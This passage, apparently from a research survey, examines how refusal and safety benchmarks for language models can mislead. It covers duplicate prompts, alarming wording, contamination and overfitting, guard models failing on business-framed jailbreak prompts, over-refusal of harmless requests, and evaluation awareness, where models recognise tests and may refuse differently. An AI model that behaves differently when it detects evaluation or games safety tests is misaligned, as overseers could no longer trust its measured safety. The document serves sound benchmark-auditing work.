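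Samples of this size support very few comparisons. In Beyer and colleagues' example, a method that succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts has a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. If 2 of 40 answers in a refusal test are unsafe, the 95% Wilson interval for the unsafe rate is 1.4% to 16.5%.

Duplicates also mean that two teams reporting results on "50 prompts from AdvBench" may have run noticeably different tests. If AdvBench had 40 near-copies of one request, a random draw of 50 prompts would usually include between one and seven of them, so that request could account for anything from 2% to 14% of the score.

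Beyer and colleagues accept that academic researchers have limited computing resources, and some automated attacks need hundreds of thousands of passes through the model for each prompt. But they argue that using a subset saves less computation than it seems to, because a fair comparison requires rerunning earlier methods on the same subset. They recommend using the full set or, where that takes too much computation, a fixed subset that everyone shares. A plain refusal test needs only one response per request, so there is little reason to run only part of the list.

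An audit should also look for requests that are not clearly harmful. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries, and not every developer would want a model to refuse these questions. A lower refusal rate on such items may reflect a different policy rather than a weaker safeguard. They suggest keeping only content that most or all developers consider harmful, and regard StrongREJECT, whose creators first compared several developers' rules, as a step in that direction.

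### Alarming words in harmful requests

To check the vocabulary, the tester reads a list of the most frequent words and short phrases in the set. Golchin and Wetter did this for AdvBench and HarmBench together, using the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. They left out common function words and instructions such as "write". The lists were full of openly alarming terms. Some, like "steal", are alarming in themselves, while others, like "without getting caught", combine ordinary words into a phrase that implies a bad purpose.

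Golchin and Wetter argue that people with bad intentions rarely write this way. That is plausible, but they did not compare the lists with a sample of real malicious requests. They also counted the phrases before merging near-duplicates, so a phrase could make the list only because it appeared in many copies of the same prompt. Counting after the merge would fix this, and a company with logs of real requests could compare their wording with the lists.

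They then tested whether the wording affects models' answers. When they rewrote the merged AdvBench prompts without openly alarming language, the mean unsafe-answer rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. They conclude that the models were mostly reacting to alarming words rather than harmful intent, and that scores on these sets overstate safety.

The increase is too large to dismiss easily, but the conclusion about words is less secure. The rewriting changed more than vocabulary, so some of the new requests may have asked for something less harmful. GPT-5.1 also judged the answers to the requests it had rewritten, so the same mistake could affect both steps.

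Golchin and Wetter reply that the judge had to compare each answer with the purpose of the original request and rate the answer as safer if it no longer served that purpose. They also had three experts label 100 randomly chosen responses. The judge agreed with the majority of the experts on 90% of the safety labels and 94% of the labels for whether the answer would work in practice. The experts agreed with one another less often, on 82% and 77% respectively.

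These figures are less impressive than they look because most of the answers had the same label. If about 88% of the sampled answers were unsafe, a judge that called every answer unsafe would have agreed with the experts about 88% of the time. Still, judge errors cannot explain much of the result. Even if 10% of all answers were safe ones that the judge called unsafe, the unsafe-answer rate would still be around 78%. The check does not show whether the rewritten requests were equivalent to the originals, since the experts labelled responses and did not compare pairs of requests.

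The authors also have a commercial interest. Both work for Labelbox, which sells data for training and testing AI models and benefits if customers lose confidence in free public sets. Labelbox's *The AI Safety Illusion* presents the same findings on the company's blog. The commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong, and the paper includes the instructions and settings needed to repeat the study, but a replication by people without that interest would be very useful.

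### Smaller experiments on the same question

Experiments that change less of the prompt find smaller effects. *Which Words a Model Fears* replaced a single word with a more neutral synonym in harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight open models, while replacing an unimportant word in the same prompts changed them by at most 2 points. On harmful prompts, a similar replacement lowered refusals by 8 to 23 points, but the rated harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 4 points. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms kept the meaning.

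Comparing prompts without rewriting them gives an even smaller effect. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a paper mainly about bypassing refusal training, Kwon (2026) sorted existing AdvBench prompts by whether they contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 100% of the prompts in both groups, which left no room for alarming words to raise its refusal rate. SmolLM2-1.7B refused 66% of the prompts with alarming words and 59% of those without. With groups of 120 prompts, this 7-point gap could easily be due to chance.

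Kwon's models are tiny by current standards, and an AdvBench prompt can be explicitly harmful without using any word from the list. Even so, the two studies make it unlikely that individual words explain most of the rise from 4% to 88%. The rest presumably comes from the other changes Golchin and Wetter made, including any change in what the requests asked for. Their result is better evidence that AdvBench scores do not carry over to less explicit requests than it is for the claim that models react only to words.

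Agreement between benchmarks doesn't show that they predict how models handle subtly harmful requests either. Cui and colleagues found that AdvBench and the harmful prompts in OR-Bench rank models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.991. But a language model wrote the OR-Bench prompts under instructions to produce text that other models would reject. If both sets consist largely of requests that are easy to recognise as harmful, their rankings will be similar regardless of how models handle subtler ones.

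### Alarming words in harmless requests

If models react to alarming words, they will probably also refuse harmless requests that contain them. XSTest tests this with 25 harmless questions in each of ten categories, including words with two meanings, figures of speech and violent acts in video games. Röttger and colleagues also edited the questions slightly to make them harmful, for example by changing the target of "kill" from a computer process to a person, so a model that reacts only to the word will treat both versions the same way.

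In 2023, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed an alarming word in an explicitly safe setting, such as a game, and partly refused the other. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting, meaning that the model is too sensitive to certain words or phrases. Some over-refusal seems to depend more on the topic than on any alarming word. Of GPT-4's 16 full refusals, 13 were of questions about the private details of fictional characters.

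Similarly, in Kwon's data, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of a sample of XSTest's harmless questions but only 8% of ordinary harmless instructions from another dataset. As Kwon notes, the two groups differ in more than their vocabulary, so the 51-point gap is an upper limit on the effect of alarming words.

OR-Bench applies the same idea on a much larger scale and needs its own audit. Cui and colleagues had a language model write up to 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and turn each one into five harmless prompts. The 80,000 prompts therefore come in families of up to five. This hardly affects the precision of a score on the full set, but it could make a score on the hard subset of about 1,000 less precise, because that subset may include several prompts from the same family.

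Some of the prompts may also be harmful. Three language models voted on whether to accept each one, and in a comparison with expert labels, the panel accepted 16% of the harmful prompts. Because few of the rewritten prompts were harmful, Cui and colleagues estimate that only about 1.8% of the accepted ones are. The share is probably higher in the hard subset, since a prompt that several leading models refuse is more likely to be harmful. Beyer and colleagues consider many OR-Bench prompts ambiguous and prefer XSTest, which is clearer but far smaller. One of their examples is a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, made in order to learn the warning signs.

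Over-refusal can also fall because a model has become less likely to refuse any prompt, including harmful ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on the hard subset dropped from 57.4% in the March 2023 version to 12.7% in the January 2024 version, but the later version refused only 62% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts. If the only change had been that alarming words no longer triggered refusals of harmless prompts, the model would have kept refusing the harmful ones.

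Harmless wording can also trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the openly harmful words from harmful training examples, leaving only the harmless phrasing. In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this leftover phrasing than the harmless requests they answered. A model trained on many similar prompts may therefore learn to refuse their sentence patterns as well as their subject, which a list of alarming words would not reveal.

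## Testing whether a model has been fitted to the public prompts

A model is overfitted to a public prompt set if it refuses the requests in the set more reliably than comparable requests from elsewhere. Neither an audit of the prompts nor the model's score on them is enough to detect this.

### Four routes from a public list to a higher score

The most obvious way to fit a model to the public prompts is to train it on exact copies of them. A web crawl may pick up the copies, or a developer may add them on purpose, each paired with a refusal. Derived prompts are harder to trace. They include translations, paraphrases and new requests that a language model wrote from the public ones, and a developer who uses them may not know where they came from.

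A developer can also train on prompts in the same style as the test without using any of the test prompts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained models on 100 HarmBench prompts and tested them on another 100 from the same set. Close to 99% of the jailbreak attempts on the second hundred failed. This split is fair for comparing two training methods that used the same prompts, but both halves share their origin, topics and phrasing, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle requests from another source. Such gains can be narrow. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding safety policies from the training portion of the PolicyGuardBench benchmark raised a small guard model's score on the test portion from 64.78 to 70.26, but improved its scores on two other benchmarks only slightly.

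Finally, a team can overfit without training on the prompts, by trying many versions of a method and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 200 public prompts, and each version's true rate of unsafe answers is 5%. If the results vary independently, the best version will have a measured rate of about 2.4% on average, but its expected rate on new prompts is still 5%. Real versions resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller, but it grows with every version that the team tries and doesn't report. Public prompts are also used to develop new safety methods. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 300 AdvBench prompts to locate the internal signals that its training method strengthens.

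| Route | What could reveal it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | A text search of the training data | Training data that the developer keeps secret |
| Derived prompts | A search by meaning in open training data | Filters that only match strings of words |
| Same style of prompt | New prompts of equal difficulty from another source | New prompts that imitate the benchmark |
| Selection by score | New prompts that the team never used for choosing a version | Trials that the team doesn't report |

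Comparing models released before and after a prompt set was published can also help. Nobody can copy, paraphrase or select on a prompt set before it exists, so a model that predates the set should gain no advantage in those ways. The test is weaker at detecting whether a model has been fitted to a style of prompt, because a new set may imitate an older one. Much of HarmBench, for example, imitates AdvBench. The test also doesn't work for a model that the provider has silently updated since its release.

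Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by which remedies fail against it. In their scheme, keeping the test prompts private prevents only direct contamination, which covers copies and rewritten versions of the test items. It doesn't prevent distributional contamination, where the items are new but follow a pattern the model knows well from training. For that, they recommend choosing a set of changes that keep the task the same, such as new names or irrelevant extra clauses, and reporting how much the score changes. On a refusal test, the score could also change because of ordinary sensitivity to wording, which Zhou and colleagues found even without evidence of training on the prompts.

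### What searches of open training data have found

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models, but they can search Olmo 3's because its developers published it. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data for duplicates of four reasoning and coding benchmarks. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data, although the developers had filtered out the test items they recognised. They have since corrected the error.

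Reworded duplicates were even more widespread. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one training example that posed essentially the same task, as did 75.9% of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces. Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. The best single filter caught 6.5% of those for CodeForces, and all the filters together caught 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. A developer's assurance that it has filtered out benchmark prompts is therefore weak evidence that it has removed paraphrases of them.

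The study then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The table shows the model's gains in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain on the half it trained on | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | about 20 | about 20 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | 17 | 9 |

Scores on related benchmarks from other sources mostly did not improve, although one was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it. Training on text that merely resembled MuSR questions made almost no difference. But a mixture with only four reworded duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the study's estimate of the natural rate, raised accuracy on unseen MuSR questions by 10 to 11 points.

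These results undermine a common check for overfitting, which is to train a model on half of a public set and compare its scores on the two halves. The MuSR result shows that the scores can match even when the gain is specific to the benchmark. Testing whether the model has learned something general requires prompts from outside the benchmark.

None of the four benchmarks measures refusal, so the results may not carry over to refusal tests. A duplicate of a coding problem teaches the model a solution, whereas every harmful request in a refusal test has the same correct response, and the model only has to learn which requests to refuse. That might make a familiar style of prompt even easier for the model to exploit, or it might make refusal generalise better. A similar search of Olmo 3's data for AdvBench and HarmBench prompts would at least show how common copies are.

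### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Guard models show the largest reported gap between results on public and new safety prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young considers the pattern consistent with severe overfitting and suggests contamination as a possible cause.

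However, the two groups of prompts differ in their share of harmless prompts as well as their age. If the study's stated totals are correct, the public group has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new group has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. A guard that never flagged anything would be right on 38% of the public prompts and 7% of the new ones, a gap of more than 30 points, without having learned from any prompt. The totals are in doubt because the study's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, 100 more than the stated total. The error is among the harmless prompts, where the entries add up to 610 but the printed total is 510.

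The published figures are enough to estimate the results on harmful prompts alone. The ranges in the last two columns below allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts | Harmful new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
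| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point drop disappears because the model missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both groups. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop also disappears. Young credits this model with the best generalisation, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts, whether public or new. The three most accurate guards still show a large drop, which needs an explanation.

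One explanation is that the new prompts are harder. More than half of them present a request as academic research or company business, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Taken together, the guards got 96.8% of their verdicts on business-framed prompts wrong, compared with 8.9% to 27.8% across JailbreakBench's categories. They also got 56.9% wrong on a public collection of jailbreak prompts from 2022 and 2023, which had been available for training for about two years. The kind of prompt therefore clearly has a large effect on accuracy, whether or not the prompt is public.

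Another possible explanation is that the labels don't match what the guards were built to block. The study's examples of new prompts include a question about which household chemicals people should never mix and a customer's plea for a late refund after a death in the family. The study appears to count both as prompts that a guard should block, but a general-purpose guard that lets them through has arguably made the right decision. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (Cohen's kappa 0.89), which shows that they applied the same standard but not that the guards' developers share it.

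The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B could therefore come from overfitting, harder prompts, disputed labels or a mixture of these. Young accepts that the study cannot prove contamination, and that a difference in the type of prompt or in the models' real abilities could explain the gap. Separating these causes would have required new prompts that matched the public ones, or a guard model that could not have been trained on the public ones.

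Young also tested whether the prompt template affected the results. Five guards judged all 1,445 prompts under seven templates, six from different guard models and one generic. The next table shows each guard's lowest and highest accuracy across the templates, along with its drop in accuracy from public to new prompts.

| Guard model | Lowest and highest accuracy | Spread (points) | Public-to-new drop (points) |
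|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8–86.8% | 1.0 | 57.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1–82.3% | 1.2 | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.1–62.4% | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 54.3–61.1% | 6.8 | 40.6 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 48.6–69.3% | 20.7 | 38.6 |

For ShieldGemma-2B, the choice of template mattered more than the difference between many pairs of guards. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most stable guard across templates but had the largest drop, which counts against Young's suggestion that such stability may be a sign of good generalisation. Changing the template does not change the request, so a guard that has memorised the request can still recognise it. Template tests can therefore detect sensitivity to format, but they are nearly useless for detecting overfitting to a list of prompts.

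Chat models may overfit too, but their training is much more varied than a guard model's, so these figures, including the 57-point drop for one guard model, can't be used to estimate how much.

### Comparing with a model older than the public set

A better design compares the model with another model that could not have trained on the public prompts. Suppose a developer's new model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a public set and 80% of those in a new set. A reference model that predates the public set refuses 90% of the public requests and 84% of the new ones.

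| | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 98% | 80% | 18 points |
| Older reference model | 90% | 84% | 6 points |

The reference model can't have overfitted to the public set, so its 6-point drop suggests that the new requests are somewhat harder to recognise or less clearly harmful. Subtracting it leaves

excess drop = (98 − 80) − (90 − 84) = 12 points

Only these 12 points suggest overfitting, and only if several assumptions hold. The extra difficulty of the new requests must lower both models' scores by the same number of points. The reference model must not have trained on the earlier datasets from which the public set was built, and neither model can have trained on the new requests. The judge must be equally accurate for both models on both sets. Both developers must also want their models to refuse the same things. If the newer model is designed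 to answer more borderline requests, and the new set contains more of them, the calculation will count a difference in policy as overfitting.

The assumption about equal difficulty is doubtful when one model refuses close to 100% of requests. The reference model's share of unrefused requests rises from 10% to 16%, a factor of 1.6. If the tested model's share had risen by the same factor, it would have gone from 2% to 3.2%, and the excess drop would be 16.8 points instead of 12. A tester can limit this problem by choosing new requests on which the reference model scores about the same as on the public ones, then checking the match with a second old model.

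Small prompt sets would make the result uncertain as well. With 300 prompts in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, the standard error of the excess drop is

SE = √[(0.98 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 300] ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 5 to 19 points. With 100 prompts in each set, the interval would just include zero. Both models answer the same prompts, so a calculation that pairs their answers would probably be more precise.

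Even a clear excess drop doesn't show which route caused it, so the tester can add two sets between the public prompts and the new ones, one of paraphrased public prompts and one of new requests in the same style. An excess drop on the paraphrases points to memory of the exact text. A further drop on new requests in the same style points to training on the particular requests, or to selection by score. If the drop appears only on requests in a different style, the model has probably learned the style, perhaps including the alarming words that Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench. The reference model has to answer all four sets too, because ordinary sensitivity to wording could produce the same pattern.

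### Rankings on newly generated prompts

A public set can overstate every model's refusal rate and still put the models in roughly the right order. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It describes a system that generates new harmful requests from a database of real AI incidents, then rewrites some of them. People who checked a sample of 200 requests agreed on the label for 93.5% of them. The system keeps the requests that best separate strong models from weak ones, and the final ranking comes from a different group of models. The study tested 24 models in all and compared the ranking with results from existing fixed tests.

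Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. For every pair of models, the two rankings either agree or disagree about which is safer, and without ties

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they are unrelated and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Ranking models by their average score on seven fixed refusal tests gave a tau of 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.84) with the ranking on all the new prompts, 0.732 with the ranking on prompts taken directly from incidents and 0.735 with the ranking on the rewritten ones. A tau of 0.73 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 87% of pairs of models. HarmBench alone had a tau of 0.64 on the ten models with available results.

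The new rankings vary somewhat between runs of the generator, which limits how closely the fixed tests can match them. Rankings from three independent runs had an average tau of about 0.93, or agreement on roughly 97% of pairs. The fixed tests agree with the new prompts much better than chance, but clearly less well than two newly generated sets agree with each other. Overfitting to the fixed tests could cause some of that shortfall, and so could differences in topic, difficulty and judge.

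The result depends on comparing the new prompts only with other refusal tests. The leaderboard that supplied the fixed tests combines seven refusal tests with two that check whether a model's output contains harmful language. Those two tended to rank the models in the opposite order, and the combined score had almost no correlation with the new prompts (tau of −0.016). Someone who looked only at the combined score might blame overfitting for a mismatch that comes from averaging different properties.

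The agreement also doesn't show that models are free of overfitting, because training on public prompts could raise every model's score by the same amount without changing the ranking. The absolute scores in SSP-Bench don't show how large such a rise is, partly because the system deliberately selects prompts on which models differ. The paper also reports conflicting scores for the same models. For example, Gemma 3 27B answers safely 85.5% of the time in one table and 13.5% in another, apparently with the same judge. That discrepancy would also change the model's rank, so the exact correlations warrant some caution.

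Public refusal scores can help a buyer choose between two models even if both scores are too high, as long as they rank the models correctly. A correct ranking is little help to a developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, who needs the score itself to be accurate.

### Whether models recognise benchmark-style prompts

A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it hasn't trained on that test's prompts. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Angulo and colleagues leave it out of their scheme because it is distinct from contamination. The comparison with an older model could miss it completely. If the public and new prompts both look like test questions, a model that refuses more often during tests will score too high on both, and the excess will cancel out.

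Much of the evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) showed that such a probe can detect the format of a test rather than whether the model is being tested. Researchers usually train the probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which differ in layout as well as purpose. Devbunova trained one this way on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, then applied it to ordinary users' questions that a language model had rewritten in benchmark form, for example with four answer options. The probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It labelled none of a set of conversational test items as tests, and rewriting ordinary questions in a formal tone had almost no effect.

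When the training data included both layouts for both purposes, the probe did much better, wrongly labelling only 7.2% of the rewritten user questions as tests and recognising all the conversational test items. So the model's activations may contain some information about purpose, but a probe trained in the usual way doesn't isolate it. For this reason, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) adds controls for such surface cues.

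Devbunova also ran both probes on the 520 prompts of AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, and neither probe labelled any of them as a test. This fits the finding about layout, since most of these prompts are plain requests without answer options. But the result is weak evidence that models can't recognise refusal benchmarks, because the probes learned what a test looks like mainly from school and general-knowledge questions, and a model could recognise AdvBench by features that such questions lack. The study also used only one small model, which does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

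Reasoning models sometimes state that they are being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, looked for such statements in the written reasoning of QwQ-32B and three training stages of OLMo 3 on safety tests that included SORRY-Bench and StrongREJECT. Using a language model to detect the statements, they found them in 12.6% to 51.8% of responses, depending on the model and the test. In OLMo 3, the rates were similar after the first two stages and much higher after the last, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. That stage may teach a model to work out what an evaluator wants, but they did not test this explanation.

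The rate depends heavily on the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of such statements in at least 93.9% of responses to another benchmark, MASK, for each of six models, two of them from the OLMo 3 family. The two studies used different scoring rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, a tester can't assume that a model that rarely mentions being tested on one benchmark will rarely do so on another.

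It is less clear whether recognizing a test raises refusal rates. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) compared responses whose later reasoning mentioned a test with responses whose later reasoning did not. In one comparison, the refusal rates were 46.5% and 44.9%, respectively. The groups may have differed from the start, because a request that looks more harmful may prompt both a refusal and a remark about testing. Experiments that change the model's internal state avoid that problem, but the change can also affect refusal directly. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reducing test awareness affected compliance with harmful requests differently across models. When Feng, Minegishi and colleagues suppressed QwQ-32B's statements about being tested, refusals also fell, but the missing statements accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall, with intervals that include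 zero. About half of the fall came from the intervention's direct effect on the model's refusal mechanism.

Testers can count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, separately for public and new prompts. A much higher rate on the public prompts would suggest that the model recognises them. A rate of zero would not rule out recognition, since the reasoning may not include everything that affects the model's answer.

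### Training on known prompts as a repair

If a developer finds that a model gives harmful help with a request on a public list, training the model to decline that request is sensible, because anyone can read the list and send the request. Leaving the fault in place to protect the benchmark would put the measurement above the people it is meant to protect. Unlike a memorised answer to a mathematics exam, which is of little use to anyone, a memorised refusal still prevents harm when somebody sends that request.

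But the repair changes what the score means. Before it, a tester could use the public list as a sample to estimate how the model handles similar requests. Afterwards, the list works more like a regression test in software, which checks that old faults have not come back. A 99% refusal rate is then evidence that the model declines these particular requests, but it gives little information about others.

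Angulo and colleagues make a similar distinction. They count earlier access to test material as contamination only when it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the ability the score is supposed to measure. The same training run can therefore be harmless or misleading, depending on what the developer claims. A developer can legitimately train on AdvBench, say so and report the result as a check on known faults. Reporting the same result as evidence of general safety would misuse the test, even if the overlap was accidental. Training on HarmBench's test prompts also breaks that benchmark's own rules, whatever the developer claims.

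The repair can be too narrow and miss paraphrases, or too broad and increase over-refusal. A developer can check for both by testing paraphrases of the requests the repair targeted, along with harmless requests in the same form. The developer also needs to test new harmful requests that were not used in the repair, to see whether it also works on requests it did not target.

Few developers disclose enough for a reader to tell whether a better refusal score reflects fixes for the public prompts or an improvement that generalises to other prompts. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form for every published score that includes, among other things, which kinds of contamination the developer controlled for, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. They had two outside coders examine 41 model releases and evaluation papers, and none of the documents addressed all five kinds of contamination in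 their scheme. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the detailed counts are unreliable. For refusal scores, the most useful entry would be a list of the public prompt sets the developer used in training and those it used to choose between versions of the model.

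## Building a refusal test that is harder to fit

Testers can't stop developers from training on published prompts, but they can design tests on which such training helps less. Three recent benchmarks take different approaches. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs new harmful prompts written by experts with harmless ones and keeps some of them private. MLCommons's AILuminate gives developers practice prompts and scores models on hidden ones. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, introduced its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public evaluations with one that the company developed itself.

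### Defining the harms and writing the prompts

A refusal test needs a list of harms to determine which refusals are right. Knight and colleagues based theirs on US and international law and divided it into three domains (mass-casualty weapons and explosives, political violence, and crime for profit) and ten subdomains. They left out offensive hacking because they found it hard to set an objective threshold for harm. Artificial Analysis limits its index to harms that are "near universally condemned" and have no legitimate use, so it omits bias, manipulation and most privacy issues.

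A narrow list of harms avoids disputes over what a model should refuse, such as those over the copyright requests that made Zhang's results unstable. But the score covers only the harms on the list, and a longer list leaves fewer prompts for each one. The public part of FORTRESS has nine prompts on illegal weapons, so a single prompt can move the score for that subdomain by 11 points.

Experienced red teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, wrote the FORTRESS prompts after trying out tactics on current models in March and April 2025. A second expert reviewed each prompt. Models released before then could not have trained on these prompts. The method is slow and expensive, and it can be unfair, because prompts written while probing one developer's model may work best against that developer's models. Knight and colleagues therefore devoted about a fifth of the work to models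 from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth to models from other developers. They also tested five open models that had not been used in writing the prompts. These scored in the same range as the rest, which they take as a sign of little bias. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how any of the models would have scored on prompts written without access to a model.

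Reusing public prompts takes less work than writing new ones, but they need cleaning, and developers can train on them. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates, malformed items and prompts with no clear harmful intent.

A third option is to have a language model write the prompts, as SSP-Bench does from records of real incidents. New batches then take little effort to produce, but a later batch may be easier, less harmful or about different topics, so a change in the score may come from the prompts instead of the models. Canesse and colleagues, who used Mistral Large to write variants of each request, checked about 50 groups of variants by hand before finalizing their instructions. They then repeated the work with GPT-4o and got stable results, which shows that their findings don't depend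 on one generator, though the prompts from both models may still differ from what people really send.

A tester can also run each new batch on two or three old open models, whose weights never change. If their scores change by more than chance would explain, the new batch is harder or easier than earlier ones.

### Pairing each request with a harmless one

FORTRESS pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. For example, one harmful prompt concerns repeating a famous robbery with modern means, and its harmless counterpart asks for a historical account of the robbery. Training a model to refuse everything that resembles the public prompts would lower its risk score but raise its over-refusal score.

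For each harmful prompt, the experts wrote a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the response contains specific kinds of harmful help. If the judges answer yes to two questions out of five, the response scores 40, and the model's risk score is the average over all prompts. This differs from the rate of unsafe answers, because a risk score of 20 could mean full help with a fifth of the requests or a little help with all of them.

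Knight and colleagues tested 26 models from 2024 and 2025 on the public prompts. On average, the models had a risk score of 42.4 and refused 4.3% of the harmless prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.1, but refused 21.8% of the harmless prompts, more than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 1.4% and had a risk score of 66.3. The trade-off varied between models. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.7 and refused 5.2% of the harmless prompts, about a quarter of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share.

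These are averages over two separate lists, so they don't use all the information in the pairs. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful prompts and answers 90% of the harmless ones could handle both prompts correctly in anywhere from 80% to 90% of the pairs. Testers can show how often the model tells the two apart by reporting the share of pairs it gets entirely right.

One harmless counterpart per harmful request may also be too few to show what a model reacts to. *PatchBench* uses ten. Five keep the structure of the request but replace the harmful aim, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless context. Another 19 variants keep the harmful meaning but change the wording, language, spelling or punctuation. Canesse and colleagues used these to test methods that alter a model's internal activations to stop it from giving particular harmful answers. They report the share of harmful variants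 that the altered model refuses and the share of harmless counterparts that it doesn't refuse. Some methods did well on the first measure but badly on the second, while the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, hardly changed. A developer who checks a safety repair only against a capability test can therefore miss a large rise in over-refusal.

Testing ten neighbours per request means paying for ten times as many responses to harmless prompts, and someone has to check that the neighbours really are harmless.

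### Keeping some prompts private

Developers can't copy or paraphrase prompts they have never seen, or use scores on them to choose between versions of a model. For this reason, the security company Gray Swan keeps all the items private in the 17 benchmarks of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 78 model releases. A partly private test like FORTRESS can also help detect overfitting, because a model that does much better on the public part than on the private part may have been fitted to the public part.

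Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard combines 1,010 harmful prompts, of which 500 are public, and Scale AI has not published separate scores for the two parts. They can be estimated for older models, because Knight and colleagues reported scores on the public prompts alone. If the leaderboard weights every prompt equally and scores the responses in the same way, then

private score = (1,010 × combined score − 500 × public score) / 510

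| Model | Public risk score | Combined risk score | Implied private risk score | Harmless prompts refused (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 14.8 | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 20.6 | 18.6 | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3 | 47.2 | 44.1 | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.1 | 74.4 | 70.8 | 0.5% |

The same calculation for twelve models gives each a risk score 2 to 9 points lower on the private prompts than on the public ones. Overfitting to the public prompts would have made the private scores higher, and all twelve models came out before the public prompts did. The private prompts are probably somewhat easier to refuse.

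Newer models could have trained on the public half. Older models did better on the private half, so if a newer model had the same risk score on both, that would be a warning sign of overfitting. Scale AI could check for this by publishing the two scores separately for every model.

AILuminate's split has a different weakness. When practice and hidden prompts come from the same process, a model can learn their common style from the practice prompts and do equally well on the hidden ones. This happened in an experiment that trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR. A private set protects better against this if different people write it from different material. However, the two sets may then also differ in difficulty, and the tester needs to run older models on both sets to measure that difference.

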